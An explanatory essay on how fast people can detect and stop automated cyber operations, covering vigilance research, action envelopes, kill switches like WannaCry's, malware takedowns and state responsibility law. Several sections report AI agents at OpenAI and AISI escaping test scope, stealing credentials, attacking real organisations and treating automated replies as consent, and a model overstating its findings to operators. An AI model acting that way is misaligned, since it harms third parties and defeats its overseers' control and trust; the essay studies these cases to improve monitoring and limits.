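The entry for 29 July is the most instructive, because it shows that one little-used version was still running after OpenAI thought it had shut down the whole family by 23 July. OpenAI took hours to start stopping the agents and ten days to make sure no copy remained. Much of that work was precautionary, since the dangerous test was already blocked on 20 July. Making sure no copy remained would be much harder for a state that had released a program into foreign networks, where it could not search every machine.

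### Could anyone have approved each step?

The agents in the Hugging Face case had no person in the loop. For GTG-1002, the spying campaign in which AI did most of the work, Boboila and colleagues report about thirty targets and only four to six decision points that involved human operators. According to Anthropic's report, the operators approved steps such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take.

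A person at those points could judge in general terms whether to go ahead, since a spy knows which organisation the campaign is after and what sort of documents would be useful. The same person could not have judged the individual steps, because there were far too many. By the Hugging Face figures, for example, approving 17,600 actions at 30 seconds each would take nearly 147 hours, longer than the whole operation lasted. Six approvals spread over that many actions would each cover about 2,900.

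The operators also depended on the system's reports. Anthropic reported that its model sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have credentials that did not work. These false claims of success mostly wasted the attackers' time, but an omission could harm someone else. For example, if a summary described a database server as belonging to the target and left out that a hospital in another country also used it, an operator could read the whole summary and approve the next step without knowing that a third state was involved.

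The operators are still responsible for their part in the campaign, because they chose the targets and let it continue. But a state could not prove much about its care by pointing to a human approval. The useful evidence would be what the approver saw, how long they had to look at it, and whether they could realistically have refused.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the operation extended and banned accounts as it identified them. The complete shutdown therefore took ten days, though the first bans came sooner. It took that long even though Anthropic was unusually well placed to act, since the attackers were using its own service and it could close their accounts without touching a foreign machine.

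### How well people supervise machines

If nobody can approve every step, the alternative is a person on the loop, who has to keep watch. Psychologists have tested how well people do this since the 1940s. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) asked observers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. A security analyst's work is more varied, so the exact figures don't apply to it. But the observers got worse after only half an hour, and a cyber operation can run for days.

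People also monitor less carefully when an automatic system is monitoring too. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several flight-simulator tasks at once, alongside an automatic system that detected engine faults but sometimes missed them. The volunteers caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82 per cent when it varied. Volunteers whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all of them. An operator who supervises a dependable program alongside other duties is working under the conditions in which the volunteers missed the most faults.

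Linda Skitka and colleagues found a similar effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a study of 80 students in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention, and the others had only the instruments, which showed both groups the same information. When the aid failed to prompt them, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had never had an aid.

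People stop reading requests for approval. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the screens on which phone users had to accept an app's permissions before installing it. Only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permissions. In a survey of 308 users, 3 per cent correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

These experiments are old, and the participants were not security analysts supervising AI agents. Professionals have training and more at stake, though they also face many more alerts. The experiments fit the weekend at Hugging Face fairly well, when the signals existed and nobody gave them the right weight. They fit 27 June less well, because OpenAI's staff investigated the alert and traced it to its source, but then drew the wrong conclusion. More vigilance might not have changed that.

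### Which part took longest

The published dates divide the response time roughly into two parts. Detection runs from the first sign of the activity until people who could stop it knew about it. Decision and action, which the dates don't separate, run from then until the first effective interruption.

| Activity | First sign | Detection | Decision and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' first unintended internet access at OpenAI | 26 May, 18:24 | About a month, to the alert of 27 June | About 8 days, to the incident of 5 July |
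| Agents' renewed internet access at OpenAI | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 days 12 hours, to the alert of 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes, to the first stopped runs |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Probably at least 43 hours, to Monday 13 July | Probably at most 14 hours, to the end of access |

Detection took the most time in every row, and 98 per cent of the total in the second. A faster shutdown would have saved OpenAI a few hours on 19 July and Hugging Face perhaps a few more on 13 July, but it would not have prevented the intrusion.

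People at OpenAI intervened too late to prevent the first loss of Hugging Face's data. That loss came a little over 45 days after the agents' first unintended access, and people at OpenAI began stopping the runs after 54 days. One could argue that the agents in May belonged to different training runs and that the count should start after the restart. The intervention was still late by that count, since the first loss came after 76 hours and the response after just under 12 days.

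The most avoidable loss of time came from a wrong decision, though, not from slow detection. The right people had the alert on 27 June, two weeks before any data left Hugging Face, and they needed only to stop their own company's test. They may have made that decision very quickly, but a formula that adds up minutes doesn't measure whether a decision was right. The eight days in the first row are the time until events reopened the question.

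OpenAI has since set targets that address both problems. Its monitoring software now checks the reasoning text that models write as they work, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the staff it pages are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had people met those targets on 19 July, they would have decided to pause by about 13:03, before the credentials were stolen at 14:43. OpenAI also claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitor knowing how the agents had behaved in the incident.

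The rule for doubtful alerts may matter more than the 30 minutes. On 27 June the test kept running despite the uncertainty, whereas the new rule should pause a test when there is doubt. The rule's weakness is that hacking tests will keep setting off alarms, and each pause delays researchers. Staff who have seen many false alarms will find it easy to declare the next one false within half an hour.

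## What can people do to limit or stop an operation?

A state can't search every foreign machine its software may have reached, so its best chance to limit the harm is before launch, when developers can build in limits that work without anyone watching. During the operation, people can intervene only if they reach the software in time, and afterwards they can only clean up.

### Limits built in before launch

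The simplest limit is a target list. The developers store a description of the machines the software may affect, and the software checks each machine against it before doing anything. An expiry date makes the software stop spreading, or delete itself, after a set day. A spread limit caps the number of machines each copy may infect, or confines the software to one range of addresses. Operators can also make the effect reversible, for example by encrypting files and keeping the key instead of wiping the files.

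Developers write these limits, and the official who approves the operation decides how strict they should be. Once the software is running, the limits take effect in a fraction of a second because nobody has to notice a problem first. In the invented case, a program that checked its target list before each wipe would have spared the hospital's booking system even if the duty officer had been asleep.

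Developers can exclude only what they anticipate, though. If the gang and the hospital had rented identical servers from the same host, the hospital's machine might have matched the stored description. A narrow description may also miss the real target, and an early expiry date may end the operation before it succeeds. A state in a hurry therefore has a reason to loosen these limits, which fits Maschmeyer's argument that greater speed means less control.

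### Stuxnet's limits

Symantec engineers who analyzed Stuxnet's code in 2010 found that it had several of these limits. The worm changed motor speeds only where it found a particular type of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and be running within a certain range of speeds. Each infected USB stick passed the worm to at most three computers, and every copy would stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

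The limits on spread did not work. By late September 2010 Symantec estimated that the worm had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had seen infected addresses in more than 155 countries. The cap of three applied only to USB sticks, but the worm also spread across local networks, where it had no cap. The expiry date fell two years after researchers discovered the worm.

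As far as anyone knows, the limit on Stuxnet's effect held. Nobody has reported physical damage at any other plant. The oil company Chevron found the worm in its own network in 2010 and later said it had done no harm there. Owners still had to find and remove the stray copies, which also gave researchers and criminals a chance to study the flaws the worm used.

Stuxnet's target was also unusually easy to describe, because very few buildings contain that combination of equipment. A program meant to wipe an ordinary office server has no similarly distinctive description to check against, so its damage is harder to contain this way.

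### Action envelopes

A target list is a poor fit for software that chooses its own steps, because nobody can list the steps beforehand. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a broader limit, the action envelope, which is the set of actions and targets that an accountable person authorises in advance for unsupervised operation. The system acts at full speed within the envelope, and people audit its actions afterwards. It must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take one that can't wait.

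That last rule is the strictest part of the proposal. Under the envelope, an operator who has no time to ask must not act, even though time pressure tempts operators to go ahead without asking.

Ghanem decides what belongs in the envelope by asking how severe an error would be, whether and how quickly someone could undo it, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the system's information. He measures urgency as the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. This is close to the comparison that determines whether an intervention is late, except that the owner makes it before the operation. Applied to common security tasks, the questions give results like these:

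| Action | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking security alerts | The software alone | It changes nothing on the network |
| Blocking a source of traffic | The software, inside its envelope | The block expires automatically |
| Isolating a working server | The software, inside its envelope | Someone has tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
| Attacking an isolated copy of a system | The software, inside its envelope | No outside network connection, and someone can halt it |
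| Attacking a live system | A person, for each target | A time limit, and someone present who can halt it |
| Changing the envelope | Always a person | The accountable owner records the decision |

Ghanem writes about organisations that build and test software, not about states attacking one another. But if a state applied his scheme to its own operations, a foreign network would count as a live system, and a person would have to approve every target.

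He considers reversibility the most important criterion. In his example, an agent on a commercial coding platform deleted a live database in 2025 even though the user had declared a freeze on changes. The data was restored from a snapshot, so the ability to undo the error mattered more than the user's instruction.

An envelope also needs something to check that the system stays inside it, and the check may itself be a language model. OpenAI's monitoring software, for example, can pause or terminate the activity of its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Ghanem warns that two models with similar training may have the same blind spots, and proposes a ratio to measure this:

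ρ = share of actions that are wrong and slip past the checker ÷ (share of actions that are wrong × share of independently planted errors that the checker misses)

A ρ of 1 means that the agent and its monitor fail independently. Suppose the agent leaves its envelope in 1 action out of 100, and the monitor misses 1 planted error in 20. In an operation of 17,600 actions, the length of the Hugging Face intrusion, about 9 wrong steps would escape notice with a ρ of 1, and about 44 with a ρ of 5. Ghanem therefore prefers checks that don't rely on a trained model, such as fixed rules, wherever these can do the job, and wants people to be able to halt the system from outside it.

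In a conceptual article, Ghanem presents his main claims as hypotheses. One is that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample of them within an envelope catches more errors than asking a person to approve each one. The experiments on vigilance and automation make this plausible, but he has not tested the envelope or compared the two methods.

### Execution-time limits on automated defence

Defenders also use automated software. It can isolate a machine or cancel a password within seconds, but it can do so by mistake. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose that an organisation let such software act by itself only when each action is bounded, interruptible, recoverable and reconstructable.

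The proposed boundaries are modelled on those for self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and conditions in which the car may drive itself. An organisation would specify which machines the defence software may touch, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. The organisation might allow the software to isolate an office laptop on a normal working day but forbid it to cancel every employee's credentials, or to act at all during maintenance.

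An action is interruptible if a qualified person can override it in time. Kang and colleagues express this as a probability:

P(intervention) = probability that a qualified person overrides the system within the time limit, given the system's current mode

An organisation can measure human oversight through drills. If it holds 20 drills with a 15-minute limit, and the officer on duty stops the system in time in 17 of them, it can estimate the chance of a timely stop at 85 per cent. If the officer has never practised, the organisation has no basis for an estimate, even if its chart shows a person on the loop.

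Staff rehearse undoing the software's actions to keep them recoverable, and the software loses its authority if a rehearsal fails or takes too long. The software writes its inputs, versions and commands to a log that it can't alter, so that its actions can be reconstructed. Kang and colleagues also want at least two independent ways of halting the software, in case one fails during an attack.

The paper tests the framework only on two hypothetical failures, marking each requirement as passed or failed. The marks follow from the assumptions made about each failure, so the exercise shows that the framework can classify what went wrong, but not that it would have prevented either failure. According to the paper, organisations would still have to calibrate the thresholds with data from real security teams.

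### Do AI agents stay inside their limits?

An envelope protects outsiders only if the system stays inside it. In July 2026 AISI discovered that some agents had not stayed within the scope of its own tests. It had run a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs, targeting real people and organisations:

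| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because of human vigilance.

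The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, probably overstates how often a fresh agent would do this. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left online. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route. But agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

The limits in that test were weak, because AISI had not told the agents to leave the wider internet alone and no technical control stopped them. AISI then built simulations where the internet was also fake, so that no action could hurt anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These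 rates count only completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it tried no more often.

Even when AISI clarified its instructions to say that only the listed local machines were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's report on the simulations, adds that the model frequently reasoned about the scope of the test but still often went beyond it.

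GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval step like this is worse than none, because it records consent that nobody gave. The system should treat the request as refused unless a person answers.

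The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation and behaved differently. Nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the rates. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a core hypothesis is that it attacked them because it thought they were simulated and therefore fair targets. Even if that is right, it is not reassuring, because the people were real and the limit depended on the model's guess about whether they were. AISI followed up the incident with 100 simulated scenarios.

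Instructions are therefore a weak way to enforce an envelope, and operators also need controls outside the model. AISI is tightening its network controls and adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose models had also reached real organisations during tests, has described software that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person.

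### Stopping an operation while it runs

When the built-in limits fail, people have four main ways to interfere:

| Option | Who can do it | How fast it works | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall over a command channel | The operator, or police who have taken over the channel | Seconds to send, but each copy responds only when it next makes contact | Reach copies that are offline or behind a block |
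| Revoking credentials | The victim, or the company that issued them | Minutes, once someone knows which ones the intruder has | Remove software that is already running |
| Cutting connections | The victim, its hosting company or the operator | Minutes | Repair damage, or keep the disconnected service working |
| Taking over a domain (an internet name the software contacts) | A court or the domain's registrar, or anyone if nobody owns the name | Minutes for an unowned name, often days otherwise | Stop software that doesn't depend on the name |

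These options can work against each other. In August 2010 Symantec stopped seeing new Stuxnet infections from Iran, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the worm's command servers. This was a sensible defence, but it would also have blocked any stop order from the worm's makers. A victim who disconnects a network doesn't know whether the operator is about to recall the software, and can hardly delay its defence to find out.

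An operator that controls the machines can cut off an operation quickly, as AISI did in July 2026. Its security team received an alert about unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had started acting out of scope on 25 July, so detection again took far longer than the response.

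Material the agent had left on other people's systems also remained after the runs ended. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had posted there and warn the users it had contacted. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* makes the same point about a malicious software package that an agent published during another test, since automated scanners and other users can pick up such a package after the agent has stopped.

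Taking over a domain has similar limits. In December 2020 Microsoft and the security company FireEye, with the registrar GoDaddy, seized a domain used by the intruders who had tampered with SolarWinds' network-management software. The seizure disabled many copies of the malicious code, but FireEye warned that it would not remove the intruders from networks where they had already set up other ways in.

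Potential victims can prepare for these operations. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours, detect suspicious activity quickly, and make sure they can isolate and recover systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He was responding to tests in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-protected network in every completed run. Haigh noted that the tests gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, which is a reason to invest in detection.

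### WannaCry and the kill switch

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017 at about 07:44 UTC. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used, but many organisations had not installed it.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher on a week's leave, obtained a copy of WannaCry that afternoon. He saw that it tried to contact an unregistered domain, so he registered the domain for about ten dollars. He did this routinely with malicious software to count the infected machines that contacted the domain. But WannaCry was written to shut itself down on any machine that got a response from the domain, so the registration, at about 15:03 UTC, acted as a kill switch.

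Hutchins did not know this when he registered the domain. He briefly feared he had made things worse, because a colleague had wrongly concluded that the registration had triggered the encryption.

The worm had been spreading for 7 hours and 19 minutes when the kill switch took effect. By that Sunday, Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Salim Neino, whose company Kryptos Logic employed Hutchins, told a committee of the US Congress that the worm might have affected one to two million systems before the kill switch. In England, it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. The National Audit Office estimated that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. local time, three minutes before the kill switch took effect.

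The growth formula gives a rough estimate of how much the timing of the intervention mattered. If the outbreak began with one machine and reached 200,000 in 439 minutes, the number of infected machines doubled about every 25 minutes, and another hour would have multiplied it by five. The real increase would probably have been smaller, since worms slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines and the attackers may have started with more than one. Even so, the intervention prevented a large number of infections at little cost.

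The kill switch did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. It also failed on machines that could not reach the domain, including some on networks that sent their web traffic through an intermediate server. Researchers had to ask administrators not to block the domain, although blocking the addresses that malware contacts is normally good practice. Unknown attackers then tried to take the domain offline by flooding it with traffic, which would have let the worm resume. Within two days, a variant with a different domain appeared, and another researcher registered that domain too.

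Hutchins stopped most of the outbreak in an afternoon, but others were still dealing with it more than a year later. The worm stopped production at a Honda car plant in Japan in June 2017, and a variant shut down factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018. Many other machines stayed infected without showing it. In one week of December 2018, Kryptos Logic recorded more than 17 million contacts with the kill-switch domain, from over 630,000 addresses in 194 countries.

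### Removing malware afterwards

Police in several countries now remove leftover malicious software with a court's permission and without asking each owner first. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that intruders were breaking into Exchange, its email server software, and leaving small programs that let them back in. Many owners removed these programs, but hundreds of servers still had them in April, when a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete them from servers in the United States. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so owners who did nothing remained vulnerable.

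Infected machines are rarely all in one country. In August 2023 the FBI took over the network behind Qakbot, a criminal tool that had infected more than 700,000 computers, about 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the network's traffic to its own servers, which sent infected computers in the United States and elsewhere a command to download an uninstaller. An American warrant gives no authority over computers in other countries. France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took part in the operation, but the infected computers were spread over many more countries.

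The French security company Sekoia handled the same problem more cautiously. In September 2023 it paid seven dollars for the internet address that an abandoned USB worm, a version of the PlugX tool, was still contacting. Over the next six months it saw contacts from about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. Sekoia could have sent every copy a command to delete itself, but it left that decision to each country's authorities, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". French authorities began removing the worm in July 2024. The US Justice Department obtained its first warrant that August and announced in January 2025 that the FBI had removed it from about 4,258 American computers.

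This approach respects borders, but the first removals came ten months after Sekoia gained the ability to act. That delay matters little for an abandoned worm but would be serious if the worm were about to wipe files. Whether a state may disable an attacking server abroad without the other state's consent is a separate legal question.

Removal depends on a command channel that the police can take over. It can't bring back stolen or destroyed data or stop the operators from starting again. European police removed the criminal tool Emotet from computers around the world in April 2021, three months after seizing its servers, but new versions were spreading by November. Qakbot, another criminal tool, reappeared within four months of its removal.

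### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The most informative test of a fast response was accidental. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update containing an error that made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. In that time, people noticed the problem, found the cause and corrected it, which was faster than OpenAI's staff acted on a single alert in July 2026. But they had advantages that the operator of a worm rarely has, including full knowledge of the software and a working channel to every customer.

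Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The correction protected computers that had been switched off during those 78 minutes, but most that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive it. Someone usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file, and owners of encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. Microsoft found that restarting some machines up to 15 times could work. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows customers' sensors were running again by 25 July, six days after the crashes.

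Undoing the error took a few minutes on one machine, so the effect was reversible in principle. Repeating the repair by hand on millions of machines in airports, hospitals and shops caused the delay. Ghanem's definition accounts for this by requiring that the organisation can undo an action on a timescale it can tolerate. Anyone who claims that an operation's effects are reversible should therefore say how many people the reversal would need, and how long they would take if every target needed it at once.

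CrowdStrike has since said it will release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. This is a spread limit. If the first group had been 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have needed repair after the same 78-minute response.

### The cost of stopping wrongly

CrowdStrike's software crashed computers it was meant to protect. Automated defence can also harm what it is meant to protect by stopping legitimate activity. Kang and colleagues work through two hypothetical failures of this kind. In one, defence software detects a server renaming files in bulk during an approved data transfer, mistakes this for an attack that encrypts files, and cuts the server off, so customers lose a service. In the other, clocks drift apart after maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The software mistakes the failed logins for an attack and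 cancels everyone's credentials.

Waiting for certainty has a cost too, and a simple rule shows how to weigh the two. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm that stopping now would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that pausing an AI company's hacking test for a false alarm costs £10,000 in lost time, and that failing to stop a real intrusion into another company costs £1 million. The company should pause the test if there is even a 1 per cent chance that the alert is real. If disconnecting a hospital's booking system needlessly costs £200,000 and leaving it connected during a real attack costs £300,000, staff should disconnect it only if they are at least 40 per cent sure that the attack is real. By this reckoning, OpenAI made a poor decision when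 it let its test continue on 27 June, even if the alert was probably harmless.

The sum leaves out the staff's growing doubt after many false alarms. It also leaves out the risk that stopping halfway can do more damage than finishing or never starting, for example when software has changed only some of a factory's settings. The people who design a stop therefore have to decide what state it should leave the system in. In war, the law may also require a commander to cancel an attack, whatever that does to the operation.

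Designers can do more about *C* than about the other two quantities. Kang and colleagues suggest that, instead of cancelling every credential, the software could slow down logins, ask for a second proof of identity, or block only the source of the suspicious attempts. It could do any of these on weak evidence while a person investigates.

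## Is a state responsible when its own automated operation goes further than intended?

Built-in limits sometimes fail, and a state's software then damages computers that nobody meant it to touch. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, the state is responsible if the operation is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually easy to establish if state officials released the software. Breach is harder to establish because states disagree about what they owe one another in cyberspace.

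In an invented case, a military cyber unit in state A releases a system against a server in state B. At 02:00 the system leaves its target and enters the network of a hospital in state C. The unit gets its first sign of trouble at 02:06, when an alert sounds in its control room. The system deletes the hospital's appointment records at 02:20, and the unit halts it at 02:58. The intervention window, from the alert to the deletion, is 14 minutes. The response time, from the alert to the halt, is 52 minutes, so the halt comes 38 minutes too late to save the records. Whether A was entitled to attack B is a separate question.

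### Operations by state officials

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. State organs include everyone who has that status under the state's own law, whatever their rank or function, so A's cyber unit clearly qualifies. The term can also cover people without official status. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chinese and European lawyers (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) give the example of a team that a government sets up to manage a cyber emergency and that includes a private security company. The team could count as a state organ if the government keeps full authority over it.

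Under Article 7, what officials do in their official capacity is an act of the state even if they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, so the state can still be responsible. The standard example is the case of Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from him, took him to their barracks and later killed him. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had worn uniform and used the barracks, so they appeared to be acting for the state.

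If an officer in A's unit had secretly added the hospital to the target list, A would therefore be responsible, unless the officer had acted in a purely private capacity. But Article 7 covers people who disobey, not software that goes further than intended. In the invented case, every officer may have followed orders. The conduct the law attributes to A is the officers' decision to release the system and, from 02:06, their failure to stop it.

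### Why most lawyers think autonomy changes little

Most authors who have examined the point conclude that an operation is attributable to the state whether or not the software chose its own steps. Michael Schmitt, who directed the work on the Tallinn Manual, gives the usual reason in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020). He argues that attribution depends on the relationship between the state and the people who carry out the operation. If a military unit uses an autonomous capability, the operation is the state's, even if the unit did not and could not have anticipated the consequences. Autonomy may make it harder to find out who was behind an operation, but once investigators have identified the unit, the law attributes the operation to the state as it would a manual attack.

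Samuli Haataja reaches the same conclusion in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, partly by relying on McFarland's idea that autonomy is a form of control that people exercise before release. He also considers an extreme case in which a government gives software legal personality, as the law does for companies, in order to blame the software for any damage. He thinks this would fail because international law applies to the real relationship between the state and the software, regardless of domestic labels. If the software depends completely on the state and serves only as its instrument, it counts as a state organ.

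Bérénice Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that the human conduct behind an act of the state must also have helped to cause the breach. If an operator formally supervises a system but can't influence what it does, the operator's conduct may not have caused anything. In such cases, Boutin looks to the people who developed, bought or deployed the system, such as a commander who used it without checking that it was reliable.

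In the invented case, A is responsible under both approaches. The results could differ if A had bought the system from a private developer whose design flaw sent it into the hospital. The developer's mistake is not by itself an act of A, so on Boutin's approach C would have to point to A's decision to use the system without adequate tests. C could probably do so, since someone in A's government must have approved the purchase, but it would need to know something about how A chose its software. Schmitt's approach doesn't require this knowledge. It also fits the Articles better, because they deal with the link between conduct and damage separately, under reparation.

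### Difficulties with Haataja's argument

Haataja acknowledges that officials might misuse a cyber tool for private ends, and imagines one who alters Stuxnet so that it also disrupts an Iranian company competing with the official's family business. Software has no equivalent of the uniforms that showed the authority of the soldiers who killed Caire. Haataja suggests that the victim could look at the infrastructure behind the operation, such as command servers that analysts associate with a particular state, and would then probably take the misuse for official conduct. This protects the victim, but identifying whose servers the official used doesn't establish the official's motive. An intruder can also imitate another state's infrastructure.

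Haataja's 2021 claim that a software agent cannot act contrary to its instructions, because it can only do what its programming allows, is right for a simple worm but not for a language model. Operators steer a language model with instructions in ordinary language, which are not its programming, and the model may not follow them, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did not in AISI's simulations. It would therefore be wrong to say that such an agent was only carrying out wishes its operators had translated into code.

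This objection does not defeat attribution, which rests on the officials' choice to release an agent that might not follow its instructions. That choice is an act of the state even if the agent does not follow them. Schmitt's reason for attribution is therefore stronger than Haataja's, although the two usually lead to the same answer.

### When a private group carries out the operation

Governments also leave operations to companies or hacker groups. A state is not normally responsible for private conduct, but under Article 8 it is responsible if the group acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control. How much control this takes has long been disputed. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, financed and supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had given them intelligence. The court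 still refused to attribute the contras' violations of the law to the United States, because it had not been shown that the United States had "effective control" over the particular operations in which the violations took place.

The court confirmed this test in 2007. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had meanwhile adopted a looser one, "overall control", which requires only that the state support an organised armed group and help plan or coordinate its activities. Chen and colleagues report that most courts and scholars keep to effective control, and that the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have endorsed it for cyber operations. Overall control would cover more of the deniable relationships that states like to use, but the tribunal designed it for organised armed groups, and many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to qualify. Under effective control, giving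 hackers money or tools, sheltering them and applauding them are all insufficient to make the state responsible for their operations.

The effective control test fits poorly with software that nobody can recall. The Tallinn Manual's experts take effective control to include the ability to order an operation to stop, and Chen and colleagues describe it as lasting from the start of the operation to the end. If A hires a company to release a worm with no command channel, A can order the company to stop the worm, but the company can't comply. Haataja replies that the relevant control is A's control over the company when it programmed and released the worm. This must be right, because otherwise a state could escape responsibility by choosing the most dangerous kind of software. Still, C would do better to argue that the company acted on A's instructions, since that ground doesn't require continuing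 control.

Relying on instructions raises the question of how specific they must be. In its 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice required instructions for each operation in which a violation occurred. James Crawford, who guided the Articles through the International Law Commission, thought that general instructions could be enough, and that a state that gives vague ones may be responsible for acts incidental to the task. On this view, a government that tells a contractor to disrupt a gang "by any means" takes on more responsibility than one that lists the servers to target.

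Article 7 does not apply to groups whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8, so acts beyond their instructions need a different test. The Tallinn Manual's experts give the example of a company that a state authorises to attack another state's industrial control systems. If the malware spreads to a third state and causes damage there, that damage is attributable to the authorising state because it was incidental to the mission. If the company uses the malware to attack someone else for its own purposes, the attack is not attributable to the state. The hospital's loss would therefore be attributable to A even if a contractor had released the system, since the system was still carrying out the task A had set.

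### What the sovereignty rule forbids

Once attribution is settled, C has to identify an obligation that A broke. According to Schmitt, cyber operations are most likely to break the obligations to respect another state's sovereignty and not to intervene in its affairs.

Schmitt describes two ways to violate sovereignty. A state may cause effects on another's territory, or it may interfere with a function that only governments perform, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. Interference needs no damage. Running a hospital would not usually be a function of this kind, although Schmitt treats managing a pandemic as one. C would therefore normally have to rely on effects, and states disagree about how serious these must be:

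| Position | Who holds it | When A breaches C's sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach | African Union (2024 common position) | 02:00, on entry to the network |
| Only effects above a threshold are a breach | Germany (2021) and Canada (2022), among others | 02:20, if losing the records is serious enough |
| There is no separate sovereignty rule | United Kingdom | Never |

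France's position is close to the African Union's. According to a 2019 document from its armed forces ministry, any state cyberattack on French digital systems breaches sovereignty, as does any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means. Schmitt calls this extremely broad and expects other states to hesitate to adopt it because it might bar their own operations. Much of the disagreement probably arises because states want a rule that protects their own networks but still lets them spy on other people's.

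Nearly everyone who requires effects accepts that more than minimal physical damage is enough. Schmitt reports that the prevailing view also includes permanent loss of functionality and damage that forces the owner to replace parts. His example is the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives. Deleted records are a harder case. A's operation may fall below the threshold if the hospital restores them from a backup by the next morning, but C has a much stronger claim if the loss leaves the booking system permanently useless.

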